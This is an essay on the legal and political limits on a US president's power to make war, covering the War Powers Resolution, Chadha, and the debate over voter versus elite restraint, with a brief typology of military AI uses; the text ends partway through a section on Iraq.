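# Who Can Restrain a President's War Decisions, and What This Means for Military AI

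## Who decides on war in the United States

The US Constitution splits the power to make war between Congress, which declares war and raises and funds the armed forces, and the president, who commands them. It does not settle what happens when a president orders an attack without Congress's approval. Presidents have ordered many such attacks, and PBS has noted that Congress has not formally declared war since the Second World War. Later wars have rested on narrower votes in Congress or on the president's own claim of authority.

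Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades over who can restrain a president in practice, and how. Restraint depends on a war causing losses that people can see, and on someone outside the president's circle knowing what is going on, with enough time to object and enough standing for the objection to matter. Armed forces now use AI in ways that could change any of these conditions.

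### The president's claim to act alone

When Congress has not authorized a war, presidents rely on Article II of the Constitution, which makes them commander in chief. The Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, works out how far that authority goes. *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (Anderson, 2026) sets out the two-part test that most recent administrations have used. Under this test, a president may order force without Congress if it serves sufficiently important national interests and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" fall short of war in the constitutional sense.

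The first half of the test stops almost nothing, because the lawyers ask only whether a president could reasonably think that the action serves an important interest, and a president nearly always can. The second half, whether the action would amount to war, is more demanding, though how much more is open to question. Days before US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the Office approved the raid on the ground that it would not amount to war, as AP reported in *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). According to Anderson, the lawyers used the deployments of 20,000 personnel to Bosnia and Haiti in the 1990s as a baseline, and they pointed to US casualties in Vietnam and the second Iraq war as a guide to where the threshold might lie. By those comparisons, a president can use a great deal of force without it counting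 as war.

Many legal scholars reject the claim, but federal courts have mostly declined to rule on it. The executive branch's own interpretation of the law therefore governs what the military does, and the president's lawyers can revise that interpretation when it restricts him. Anderson concedes that these legal views bind a president only as far as he wants them to.

### The War Powers Resolution, step by step

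Congress enacted the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) over President Nixon's veto as the United States was leaving Vietnam. The resolution begins with a much narrower account of the president's power, followed by the operative provisions. Under that account, he may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, with specific permission in a statute, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its forces. It does not include "important national interests" as a basis for sending forces.

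The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities or into a situation where fighting is clearly imminent, and must keep consulting until the forces are out. The law sets no penalty for failing to consult, and in practice the president decides whether consultation was possible.

Within 48 hours of sending forces, the president must write to the leaders of both chambers to explain why he sent them, on what legal authority, and how large and how long he expects the operation to be. He must also report some deployments that don't involve fighting, such as sending troops equipped for combat into a foreign country. Most presidents since Nixon have called the law an unconstitutional check on their powers but have usually filed the reports anyway, according to Defense One (2026). Only actual or imminent hostilities start the time limit that follows,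 and this has shaped how presidents write the reports. Presidents of both parties have avoided conceding in a report that hostilities have begun, as Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser at the White House, observed in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026).

The clock runs for 60 calendar days from when the president submits the report or when it was due, whichever is earlier, so on paper, withholding the report does not delay the deadline. In the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, President Trump reported to Congress on March 2, and day 60 fell on May 1. By day 60, a president must end the use of force unless Congress has declared war, has passed a specific authorization, has extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the country. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying in writing that the safety of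 the troops requires it while he withdraws them. The text does not allow him to use the extra days to finish a campaign.

*Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites a section stating that the law gives the president no authority he lacked before, so it does not entitle him to 60 days of war, as people sometimes assume. The 60 days make more sense as time for Congress to approve an operation that began without its approval. The law even sets committee and floor deadlines so that an approval can come to a vote before the 60 days run out. If Congress does nothing, the operation is supposed to end. That default is the most important part of the design, because the president needs majorities in both chambers to continue, while his opponents don't need to pass anything. All of this depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which the law never defines and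 which presidents have read narrowly.

Congress also gave itself a way to act sooner. At any time during unauthorized hostilities abroad, both chambers can pass a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature or veto, and he must then remove the forces. A committee has 15 calendar days to report the resolution, and the full chamber votes within three more. The second chamber then follows the same schedule, unless either chamber votes to do otherwise. Simple majorities could therefore order an end to a war in about five weeks if the two chambers agreed on the wording.

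### Why *INS v. Chadha* put the last step in doubt

Ten years later the Supreme Court undercut that step in a deportation case. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation after finding that it would cause him extreme hardship. Immigration law then let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension by resolution. In December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without debate or a recorded vote.

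In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court struck down this device, known as a legislative veto. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the Constitution provides a single procedure for making law. Both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president, and two-thirds of each chamber can override his veto. Whether an act of Congress is legislation depends on its effect, not its name. The House resolution changed the legal position of people outside Congress, including Chadha and the Attorney General, so it was legislation, and the House had not followed the required procedure.

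*Chadha* had nothing to do with war, and a concurrent resolution is on firmer ground in one respect than the House resolution in that case, because both chambers pass it. But it never reaches the president, and it plainly purports to change what he must do. Chief Justice Burger recalled James Madison's worry at the Constitutional Convention that Congress might dodge the veto by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote", which the drafters added a clause to prevent. That history makes it hard to be confident that the war powers provision is valid. Justice Powell, who wanted a narrower ruling, wrote that the majority's reasoning would apparently invalidate every legislative veto, and a footnote to his opinion lists the War Powers Resolution among the laws that contain one. The U.S. House of Representatives (2011) advises members in its manual to read the provision in light of *Chadha*.

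Some lawyers still defend the concurrent resolution as a way for Congress to order forces removed. *The Court Gutted Congress's War Power. It's Time to Give It Back*, an essay in Just Security, argues that the Court decided *Chadha* wrongly. A narrower argument accepts the ruling but treats war as different. Burger reasoned partly that Congress had delegated the power over deportations to the Attorney General and had to abide by that delegation until it changed the law. The War Powers Resolution delegates nothing to the president, so an order to remove forces does not take back delegated power. This argument is respectable, but it does little to address Madison's clause, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Both chambers passed a concurrent resolution against the Iran war in June 2026. Its House sponsor called it binding, according to States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House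 in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026), while NPR's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) described it as not legally binding.

### Authorizations, vetoes and money

After *Chadha*, Congress added a second route, a joint resolution ordering the president to remove forces. It has the force of law if the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto, and it gets fast-track treatment in the Senate but not in the House. A president will veto a resolution to end his own war. Trump vetoed measures of this kind on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020, and the Senate failed to override him (*US Congress passes symbolic Iran war rebuke to Trump*, Hürriyet Daily News). If all 100 senators vote, 34 can sustain a veto. So if a president disregards the 60-day limit, his opponents need a supermajority to order him to stop, even though he was supposed to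 need majority approval to continue.

Congress can also authorize force without formally declaring war. It does this through an authorization for the use of military force, a statute that permits force against a particular enemy or for a particular purpose and exempts the operation from the 60-day limit. The War Powers Resolution bars presidents from inferring authorization from a budget or a treaty, and requires a statute that specifically authorizes hostilities and states that it does so.

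Presidents can cite an authorization for military action far removed from its original purpose. In 2002, Congress authorized war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq. According to the National Constitution Center, President Trump cited that authorization for the 2020 strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and President Biden cited it in 2021 for action against Iran-backed militias. Congress did not repeal it until 2025.

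The power over money is the oldest of these instruments and probably the strongest on paper. Congress can forbid spending on an operation, as it did over the bombing of Cambodia in 1973, or it can decline to vote the extra funds that a long war needs. The president can veto a ban, but a refusal to vote funds leaves him no bill to veto. Anderson describes the usual way around a veto, which is to attach the ban to a bill the executive branch badly wants, often the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. But such bills follow a yearly schedule, and a short air campaign can use weapons that Congress has already paid for.

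### What counts as a constraint, and who imposes it

A constraint is anything that makes a president avoid, limit, delay or end a use of force he would otherwise choose. This includes informal pressure, such as a senator's phone call that leads him to cancel a strike, but excludes a statute that he ignores.

Formal constraints use legal powers, such as a statute, a spending ban or a court order. Informal constraints discourage a decision that the president can still legally make, for instance when his own party turns on him or a general criticizes the plan in public. How much formal constraints matter is disputed. Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* argues that only political constraints exist, and that Congress and the public apply them rarely and mostly after a disaster. Anderson disagrees, arguing that the law makes some uses of force easier for a president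 than others, even where it cannot forbid any of them.

These positions may be closer than they sound, because informal pressure often needs a formal procedure to get started. During Trump's first term, members of Congress who opposed his Yemen policy used the war powers procedures to force public votes. Anderson credits those votes with building enough support to write some limits into defense legislation, and adds that visible dissent among Republicans pushed the administration into further changes that no law required. Deadlines can work the same way. No court had enforced the 60-day limit, but in April 2026 the Republican senator John Curtis wrote that he would not support military action against Iran past day 60 without a vote of Congress, as CBS News reported in *Senate rejects 4th attempt to curb Trump's war powers in Iran* (2026).

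The effect of restraint also depends on whether it comes before or during a war. Before a war, it can lead a president to drop a plan, shrink it or ask Congress for permission. President Obama asked for approval to intervene in Syria in 2013, and Congress declined to act. During a war, restraint has to sway a president who has already committed troops and his own reputation, and who may see stopping as losing. This later restraint is also much easier to observe. A strike that a president quietly abandoned leaves no roll call and perhaps no public record, so counting only wars and votes misses some of the restraint that worked.

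Elites are best placed to impose informal constraints. They are the legislators, military leaders and senior civilian officials who have access to decisions or inside information and whom others treat as authorities on war. Examples include the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's most senior officer. Money and fame do not make someone an elite in this sense. A film star who campaigns against a war counts as a voter with a large audience, and an executive whose company sells software to the military counts as a supplier, though suppliers can also create difficulties.

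### Three military uses of AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Suppose a crew sends a drone to circle over a stretch of coast. Its software recognizes a missile launcher in the camera image and steers the drone into it without anyone approving that strike.

In a decision-support system, software sorts the intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions, but a person still makes the formal decision. For example, a program might search a night's satellite images and rank forty likely launchers, which an officer then approves or rejects one by one. How much the officer really decides depends on how long he has to consider each launcher and what other information he can check.

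AI can also supply analysis or advice to senior leaders, well before anyone chooses targets. An official on the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, might ask a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to summarize the intelligence on a rival country's navy and estimate how that country's government would react to a blockade. The model doesn't control any weapons, but its estimate may reach the president while he is still deciding whether to fight.

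## Whether voters or elites hold a president back

A president can often get around the legal limits on war, so much of what restrains him is the loss he expects to suffer if he fights. Political scientists disagree about who can inflict that loss. The older view is that voters can, while the rival view, which Elizabeth Saunders has worked out in detail, is that elites can.

### What voters would have to do

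The voter account goes back to Immanuel Kant, who expected people to be slow to approve wars that they would have to pay for and fight in. Its modern form has four premises: voters bear the burdens of a war, they notice those burdens and blame the leader who chose the war, they punish him at the next election, and he expects that punishment. If these hold, he will stay out of wars that he doesn't expect to win or that voters wouldn't think worth winning.

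*War and the Inner Circle* (Saunders 2015) reviews scholarship built on the idea that voters hold leaders back, then argues against that idea. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam attribute democracies' good record in war to voters' ability to withdraw their consent. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues start from the number of people a leader has to keep happy. A dictator who depends on a few generals can buy their support with money and jobs even while he is losing a war. A president who depends on tens of millions of voters can't pay each of them, so he has to offer something they all share, such as victory.

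The easiest premise to doubt is that voters will punish a president for a war that goes badly. Saunders (2024) points out in *The Insiders' Game* that voters can remove a president only if he can run again. They can punish his party in a midterm election, as they did in 2006 at the low point of the Iraq war, but George W. Bush escalated the war anyway. Voters are just as unreliable in rewarding success. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both lost elections soon after winning wars, and Barack Obama's gain in approval after the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 lasted a few weeks.

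### Audience costs

The most exact version of the punishment idea is audience costs, the domestic penalty a leader suffers for making a threat or commitment and then backing down. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) uses them to explain how a government can make a threat believable when bluffing is easy. In its model of a public crisis between two governments, each can attack, back down or hold out at every moment. The longer a leader holds out, the more he will lose at home by backing down. Suppose his loss would be 30 from a war and 10 from giving up the disputed territory. At the start he would rather back down, and his opponent knows it. Once the domestic penalty passes 20, his total loss from backing down exceeds his loss from war, so he would rather fight and his opponent has reason to believe his threat.

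Audience costs therefore restrain a leader only before he makes a threat, if he foresees them and avoids threats he doesn't mean to carry out. Once he has made the threat, they push him towards war. Fearon suggested, though only as a plausible working hypothesis, that democracies generate these costs more easily than other states. His list of possible audiences included kings, rival ministers and Senate committees as well as the mass public. Saunders notes that much of the later work assumed that the audience in a democracy was the voters.

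Audience costs, the public disapproval leaders face for backing down from a threat, are hard to find in the historical record because leaders who fear them try to avoid them. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Michael Tomz (2007) addressed this problem with a survey experiment. More than a thousand American adults read a short story about a country that invades its neighbor. They were randomly assigned to read either that the president had said the United States would stay out and kept his word, or that he had threatened to push the invaders out by force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so they differed only in the broken threat. About half of those who read about the broken threat disapproved of the president, compared with about a third of those who read that he had stayed out, a difference of roughly 16 percentage points. The difference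 was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

That is a sizeable effect, but the researcher told everyone in the experiment about the broken threat. Real voters have to find out about it and still remember it when they vote months later.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) looked for the same effect in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, they argue that leaders avoid making threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether the president kept his word. A hawkish public may resent a retreat even if the president never threatened anyone. In *Audience Costs*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that the effect had decided any of them.

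The experiment and the histories can both be right. People dislike a broken threat when someone points it out to them, but presidents seldom risk breaking one so plainly. In that case, audience costs mostly affect how vaguely presidents word their threats, and probably have only a small effect on whether the country goes to war.

### What the public knows, and who tells it

The premise that voters notice has weaker support. Only 8 percent of people in one survey could say how many combat troops the United States had in Iraq in 2012. The figure comes from Saunders's book. Mara Karlin, who has advised six secretaries of defense, calls it telling in her review, one of the two from 2026 that make up Karlin and Burrows's *Elizabeth Saunders’ “The Insiders’ Game”*. The survey question was hard, and a person could judge the war sensibly without knowing the answer, but a voter who doesn't know whether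 a war is growing or shrinking will struggle to reward or punish anyone for it.

Busy people rarely study foreign policy and instead watch how politicians they trust react to it. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) and Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) describe two patterns. When elites agree, people who follow the news generally support the government's policy. When elites split, people side with their own party's politicians. Berinsky also told some Americans the true number of US deaths in Iraq and found that this hardly changed their support for the war, which is evidence against the view that voters weigh the costs for themselves.

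Elites can also reduce audience costs. According to Saunders, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the penalty for a broken threat shrinks if people hear that backing down was the right decision, or that both parties in Congress support the president. Philip Potter and Matthew Baum found that how readily democratic leaders incur these costs depends on the number of political parties and on people's access to free media. For voters to punish a blunder, someone outside the government has to know about it and voters need a way to hear about it.

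Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020) that voters influence whether leaders use force. They presented members of the Israeli parliament with a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied the information they gave about public opinion. Legislators who were told that the public favored force were more willing to use it, and they expected serious political consequences for going against the public. In separate experiments, citizens in Israel and the United States chose between hypothetical parties or candidates, and security policy affected their choices about as much as economic policy did.

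This is probably the best evidence for the voter account, since it comes partly from real politicians and supports the premise that leaders anticipate punishment. But the researchers told the legislators what the public thought. In a real crisis, people still have to form an opinion, and a president who keeps other leaders from criticizing him can do a lot to shape it. Israelis also live much closer to their wars than Americans do. Politicians probably do fear voters, and that fear leads them to try to influence the people voters listen to.

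### Why elites are a different audience

Saunders thinks presidents have to deal with elites first, and that this changes their decisions, though she doesn't think the public is irrelevant. A separate theory of elites is useful only if they do more than pass on what voters want.

Elites differ from voters in their preferences, power, knowledge and number. Surveys show lasting gaps between elites and the public over the use of force, and the public is often less hawkish. Power is also more concentrated among elites, so a senator with the deciding vote on a bill has more influence than a great many citizens who feel as strongly. Elites know more than voters, but some know much less than others. Many members of Congress ignore defense policy and watch the few colleagues who understand it, much as voters watch politicians. Finally, elites are few enough for a president to deal with individually,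 while he can only make speeches to voters. In her talk at the book's launch, recorded in Brookings' *The Insiders’ Game* (2024), Saunders observed that elites have names and known places of work, and that a president can call them into the Oval Office.

Unhappy elites can hurt a president in two ways. One is through resource costs, which they impose by withholding votes, money, cooperation or support for his other aims. A senator can stall a health bill, a committee can open an investigation or delay a nomination, and an official who thinks the war plan foolish can carry it out slowly. Often they don't have to, because the president works out who would object and adjusts beforehand, which makes the influence of elites hard to measure.

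Informational costs are the damage to a president when elites reveal facts, dissent in public or signal that a policy is failing. Political scientists compare this to a fire alarm, because voters and most of Congress rely on insiders to alert them to problems instead of monitoring the government themselves. People take more notice when the criticism comes from the president's own party or from a general close to him, because it is surprising, whereas they expect criticism from the other party and discount it.

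Presidents win elites' support with what Saunders calls side payments. Some are unrelated to the war, such as a job or a favor on another policy. Others change how the war is fought, as when a president adopts a strategy that the military prefers. Presidents can also manage information by choosing who testifies to Congress and by bringing likely critics into the inner circle or shutting them out. During the Tonkin Gulf crisis of 1964, which led to the main authorization for the Vietnam War, Lyndon Johnson misled even Senator J. William Fulbright, an ally in his own party. Johnson and John F. Kennedy both gave posts to Henry Cabot Lodge, a Republican with presidential ambitions. Appointing a rival can win over others in the rival's party, but it also gives the rival inside information and a platform.

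This bargaining explains how elites can enable a war as well as limit one. A skeptical official who has won a concession on strategy may keep his remaining doubts to himself. Voters then take the agreement among elites as a sign that the war is sound, even though the president bargained for it, and they learn of officials' doubts late or never. Elites can also force a president to narrow or end a war, as Saunders argues they did in Lebanon in the 1980s. She expects them to prevent a war mainly when the president is already leaning against it or when success looks doubtful. In August 2013, the British Parliament voted down a strike on Syria, which influenced Obama. He already had doubts when he asked Congress for approval, which it never gave.

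### Why dovish presidents end up fighting

Saunders uses "hawks" for people who look more favorably on military force and "doves" for those who tend to prefer less militarized ways of settling disputes. If elites can push in either direction, one might expect the pushes to cancel out. An old idea in political science also suggests that presidents gain by acting against their reputations. Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could open relations with communist China because nobody would suspect him of being soft on communism. By the same logic, a dovish president should find it easy to go to war, and policy should move toward the middle.

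Saunders argues that elite politics drifts towards war because hawkish presidents can follow their own preferences with fewer political concessions than dovish ones. Americans trust hawks more on national security, so a dovish president appoints a few of them for political protection and then has to listen to them. Democratic presidents have often had Republican secretaries of defense, she said at Brookings, but no Republican president has had a Democratic one. Dovish presidents also tend to have large domestic programs, which hawks in Congress can threaten to block as leverage.

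It is also easier for a hawkish president to win endorsements from doves than for a president who wants to stay out of a war to win them from hawks. The second president would benefit if John Bolton, a famously hawkish former national security adviser, said on television that the war was a bad idea, but it's hard to think what the president could offer him in return. Bolton had apparently just said something similar about sending US forces to Mexico, but a president can't count on that. A hawkish president who wants doves to support his war can promise to ask Congress or the United Nations for an authorization. Doves may also find that supporting a war helps their careers, while hawks gain much less from supporting peace.

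A dovish president ends up with what Saunders calls the dove's curse, in which he enters a war he would rather have avoided and puts in enough effort not to lose, but not enough to win. Hawkish presidents are prone to a different failure, the hawk's misadventure. They meet little resistance at the start, so they can begin an unwise war, and they have reasons to exaggerate its chances of success. If the war goes badly, their fellow hawks press them for a definite outcome they can call a victory, which may be a withdrawal.

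A dovish president can also stay out of a war, or withdraw from one, and accept the political damage. At the Brookings event, the journalist Edward Luce raised Joe Biden's 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. Biden's net approval rating had been positive until then and was negative afterwards. Luce wondered whether people objected to the withdrawal itself or to how badly it went. Either way, the example gives the next dovish president little encouragement to do the same.

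### A bargain worked through

An example with made-up numbers shows how these pressures combine. A new president thinks a war in a distant country would be a mistake. On the merits alone, he counts a full war as a loss of 60 points and a small one as a loss of 25. He also has a welfare bill worth 100 points to him, with an 80 percent chance of passing. Three hawkish senators from his own party hold the deciding votes. If he stays out of the war, they will turn on him and the bill's chances will fall to 40 percent, an expected loss of 40 points (100 × 0.4). A leading hawk could calm them by endorsing the decision to stay out, but he wants a large new weapons program in exchange, which the president counts as a loss of 35 points.

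| The president's choice | Cost of the war | Cost to the bill | Price of the endorsement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out and defy the senators | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Stay out with the leading hawk's endorsement | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Fight a small war | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Fight a full war | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The president fights the small war, even though nobody in the story thinks it is the best policy. He would rather stay out, and the senators would rather fight to win. If the leading hawk had settled for 20 points, there would have been no war.

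Now suppose the president is a hawk who is just as sure that staying out would be a mistake, and who puts the loss at 60 points. He also wants a tax cut worth 30 points to him. Dovish senators could lower its chances by 40 percentage points, so they can threaten him with a loss of at most 12 points. They offer to drop the threat if he asks Congress for a vote on the war, which he expects would lose him 5 points. He agrees and still gets the full war he wanted.

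After a year, the dovish president expects to lose 45 points by continuing the small war, more than the 40 he would have lost by staying out. But leaving now would lose him 60, the 40 for angering the senators plus, say, 20 for admitting failure, so he carries on. He also has good reason to keep the hawks from learning how limited the effort is and the doves from learning how far it may go.

Saunders sees Lyndon Johnson in much the same position in 1965. He had just won a landslide against a more hawkish opponent, and the public knew little about Vietnam, so fear of the voters does not easily explain why he escalated. Vice President Hubert Humphrey told him that 1965 was the year of least political risk for cutting losses. But hawkish Southern Democrats in Congress could wreck the Great Society, Johnson's program of civil rights and social legislation. Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national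 security adviser, argues that the program would have died in Congress if Johnson had backed away from Vietnam.

The historian Fredrik Logevall disagrees, pointing out that Johnson dominated politics after the election and that many legislators in both parties opposed escalation. Logevall accepts that Johnson worried about his domestic program, and Saunders's theory requires only that worry. But this means that a president is restrained, or pushed to fight, by what he believes elites will do. If Logevall is right, Johnson could have withstood the political damage from making peace, but passed it up because he overestimated that damage.

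Voters may still have influenced Johnson. Zaller thinks he feared latent opinion, the judgment that voters hadn't yet formed but would form if Vietnam fell. On this view, the public wanted to save Vietnam with little sacrifice, and a small war came closest to that. Saunders suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. A president can be fairly open with his own government about a middling strategy if he is courting the average voter, but he has to mislead both hawks and doves if he is trying to satisfy both. Secrecy among insiders would therefore support her explanation. The test is clever but imperfect, because presidents have other reasons for secrecy. Johnson, for example, also feared bringing China or the Soviet Union into the war.

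### Cuba, China and the reviewers' doubts

Mathew Burrows, who spent 28 years as a CIA analyst, thinks Saunders mostly passes over a crucial case, the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy was a Democrat with domestic plans to protect, and he was surrounded by hawks. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, urged him to bomb the missile sites. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviets removed theirs from Cuba. Burrows gives some of the credit to Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a book about the outbreak of the First World War. Kennedy had read it and concluded that inflexible war plans can leave political leaders without a choice.

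The Cuban missile crisis fits Saunders's theory better than Burrows allows. Kennedy told congressional leaders about his decision only after he had made it. He hid his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey because he feared how Congress and the public would react, as one would expect of a dovish president if hawks could punish him for a concession. The case does count against the idea that a dove must give up a lot to make peace, since Kennedy gave up less by keeping the concession secret. It is also a reason not to assume that more oversight always means less war; Burrows thinks it fortunate that Congress had no say.

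Burrows's other objection is that Americans could largely ignore many of the wars Saunders studied but would be unable to ignore a war with China over Taiwan. He cites a 2022 war game by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which the United States kept China from conquering the island but lost two aircraft carriers, at least 200 warplanes and about 3,000 troops in three weeks. Polls between 2018 and 2023 found that only a third to a half of Americans would approve of sending troops. Burrows hopes that in such a war the public would finally have a say in the decision.

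Voters might not restrain a president in time, because a president might have to decide within days of an invasion and most voters could respond only afterwards. Burrows does not expect elites to restrain the president instead. Members of Congress are best placed to stop a war over Taiwan, but he thinks both parties would press any president to defend the island.

Burrows also doubts that Democrats are still doves and Republicans hawks. In 2024 a Democratic president wanted to arm Ukraine, and many Republicans wanted to spend the money at home. This weakens Saunders's argument less than it seems to, because its mechanisms depend on how hawkish people are, and party is only a rough guide to that. Polarization is the more serious problem. Burrows is sure that Republicans would not have helped Biden's domestic program whatever he had conceded on Taiwan. If the other party will oppose a president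 no matter what he does, he has no reason to make concessions to it, and voters learn nothing new from its criticism. That leaves his own party, his officials and the military as the elites who can still restrain him.

Karlin admires the book but asks where elites get their information. They might learn from visits to war zones, think-tank reports or their own experience, and senior officials may be too busy to learn much at all. This matters to the theory because elites can't raise an alarm about a problem they don't know about, and a legislator who knows only what the administration tells him knows little more than a voter.

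### Weaker constraint, and the midterms of 2026

Saunders's own recent work is more pessimistic about elites. In 2018 Saunders and James Goldgeier argued that checks and balances on the presidency had eroded long before Donald Trump. Hyde and Saunders (2025) go further in *The Unconstrained Future of World Order*, which studies "domestic audience constraint", roughly the power of people at home to punish a leader for what he does abroad. They think this constraint has changed so much in the United States that the country is both less willing and less able to keep supporting the international order it has led since 1945. The decline began before Trump's first election, but Hyde and Saunders treat 2025 as a sharp break. Trump's attacks in his first term left the remaining constraints fragile, and in his second he pushed them to the breaking point. They now regard the presidency as essentially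 unconstrained in foreign affairs.

It may be slightly too strong to say that the legislature has entirely given up restraining the president. It passed the June 2026 resolution against the Iran war, though passing a resolution does not by itself end a war.

The Iran war is hard to explain with the voter account. Trump can't run for president again, so voters can punish him only through his party, in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. He began the war eight months before those elections, so fear of voters didn't stop him. A defender of the account could reply that Trump expected a quick success that voters would like, and so misjudged the war rather than ignored the public. That reply is hard to rule out, but it could reconcile almost any war with the account.

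The elite account also has difficulties. The start of the war looks something like a hawk's misadventure, because Trump didn't first have to win a vote in Congress. But he had built part of his appeal on attacking earlier presidents for failing to end their wars, so the label "hawk" fits him awkwardly. Under Saunders's theory, we would expect a hawkish president who has started a war to face pressure from his own side, and Senator John Curtis's refusal to support the fighting past day 60 without a vote is an example. Yet legislators can turn against a war because they think it unwise or because they fear losing seats in November, and we can't tell which from their votes.

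Polls are also hard to interpret, because Americans who tell pollsters that they oppose the war may have weighed its costs or may have heard politicians they trust condemn it. It would be more informative to know who turned against the war first. If Republican voters did so before prominent Republicans, that would suggest that the voters were leading. If they stayed loyal until senators from their own party broke ranks, that would support Saunders and Berinsky. Democratic voters are less informative, since many of them would probably oppose a Republican president's war without hearing anything new about it.

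The election result will also be hard to interpret, because the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, with or without a war, and voters also care about prices and other issues. Republican losses would be better evidence that voters punished the party for the war if candidates who defended it did worse than similar candidates who distanced themselves from it. Even that would not amount to restraint, since Bush escalated the war in Iraq after Republicans lost the 2006 midterms. But voters can change which elites a president faces. A new congressional majority taking office in January 2027 could call officers to testify, hold up nominations and refuse to fund the war.

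## Military leaders and civilian advisers

People inside the executive branch draft the president's war plans and have to carry them out, which gives them ways to resist that outsiders lack. But they work for him, and he can remove them, including the officers whom a new Congress could call to testify.

### How insiders hold a president back, or help him

Presidents choose from options that other people have written. Much of the writing falls to the J5, the head of strategy, plans and policy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs. The J5's office drafts military plans and coordinates them with the chairman and the president, according to CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner*. Planners can influence the president's choice without lying. If they think a proposed raid is foolish, they can attach a realistic but frightening estimate of the troops it would need. If they favor a large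 campaign, they can present it between a token strike and a full invasion, where it will look moderate.

Officials can still delay after the president has decided. They can ask for clarification, send the order to the lawyers or take their time moving ships. In a crisis that lasts a week, a week's delay has the same effect as a refusal. In Saunders's terms, delay imposes a resource cost, while leaks and testimony impose informational costs. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) notes that officers who oppose an intervention can leak to weaken support for it, and officers who want one can leak to limit their leaders' options. Testimony reveals the same facts openly. A general who answers a senator's question truthfully is not disobeying anyone, though the answer may anger his superior.

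Resigning in protest attracts attention, but an official can do it only once and loses access along with the job. Most therefore stay and bargain by offering or withholding their endorsement. These forms of restraint depend on people, because software that drafts the options in place of a staff can't testify or resign.

### Lebanon, 1982–84

In 1982, seven years into Lebanon's civil war, Ronald Reagan sent Marines there as part of a multinational force. American officials expected them to stay for a few weeks, but they stayed for nearly two years. Reagan wanted to strengthen the Lebanese government and get foreign armies to leave, but as Karlin (2026) recounts in *Shaping National Security Decisions*, he never decided how the Marines were supposed to help. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and the White House hoped for deeper involvement, and some advisers wanted US forces to support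 one side in the war directly. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, and the Joint Chiefs preferred to train, equip and advise the Lebanese army and otherwise stay out of the war.

Reagan did not choose between them. In the fall of 1983, US warships began firing on Syrian and Druze positions in support of the Lebanese army. Reagan wrote in his diary, "This still comes under the head of defense." People in Lebanon saw that the supposed peacekeepers had taken a side. Within weeks, Hezbollah bombed the Marine barracks in Beirut and killed 241 US military personnel.

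Reagan then ordered wider rules of engagement so that troops could use force in response to the attack. Weinberger apparently failed to carry out the order, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, didn't support following the president's guidance either. Saunders concludes that Reagan couldn't push the mission as far as he and Shultz wanted, partly because he had to accommodate Weinberger and the chiefs and partly because he wanted to avoid scrutiny from Congress. The growing split among his advisers eventually forced him to decide, and he pulled the Marines out in early 1984.

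Karlin thinks this was a good result. The Department of Defense had recognized that the deployment was achieving little in a failing state, and its caution helped the United States leave before it lost more. The withdrawal harmed the Lebanese, whose army disintegrated and whose state more or less disappeared.

The department's resistance may have shortened the war, but it may also have helped make the Marines a target. The disagreement that kept their mission small may have kept it vague too, and for months they were too involved to seem neutral but lacked the freedom to win anything. Reagan deserves most of the blame for that confusion, because settling the dispute was his job.

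Public opinion is at most a partial alternative explanation. A survey in September 1983 found that Americans were unsure why the Marines were in Lebanon, and Reagan wrote that "the people just don't know why we're there." This uncertainty may well have made it easier to withdraw. But only a few officials took part in the argument over the rules of engagement, so the public could hardly have decided it.

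### Iraq: an endorsement and an estimate

According to Saunders, Colin Powell, George W. Bush's first secretary of state, agreed to endorse the invasion of Iraq when Bush asked him in January 2003. He had raised concerns six months earlier, without success. Many people instead remember Powell as an opponent of the war who went along with it unhappily.

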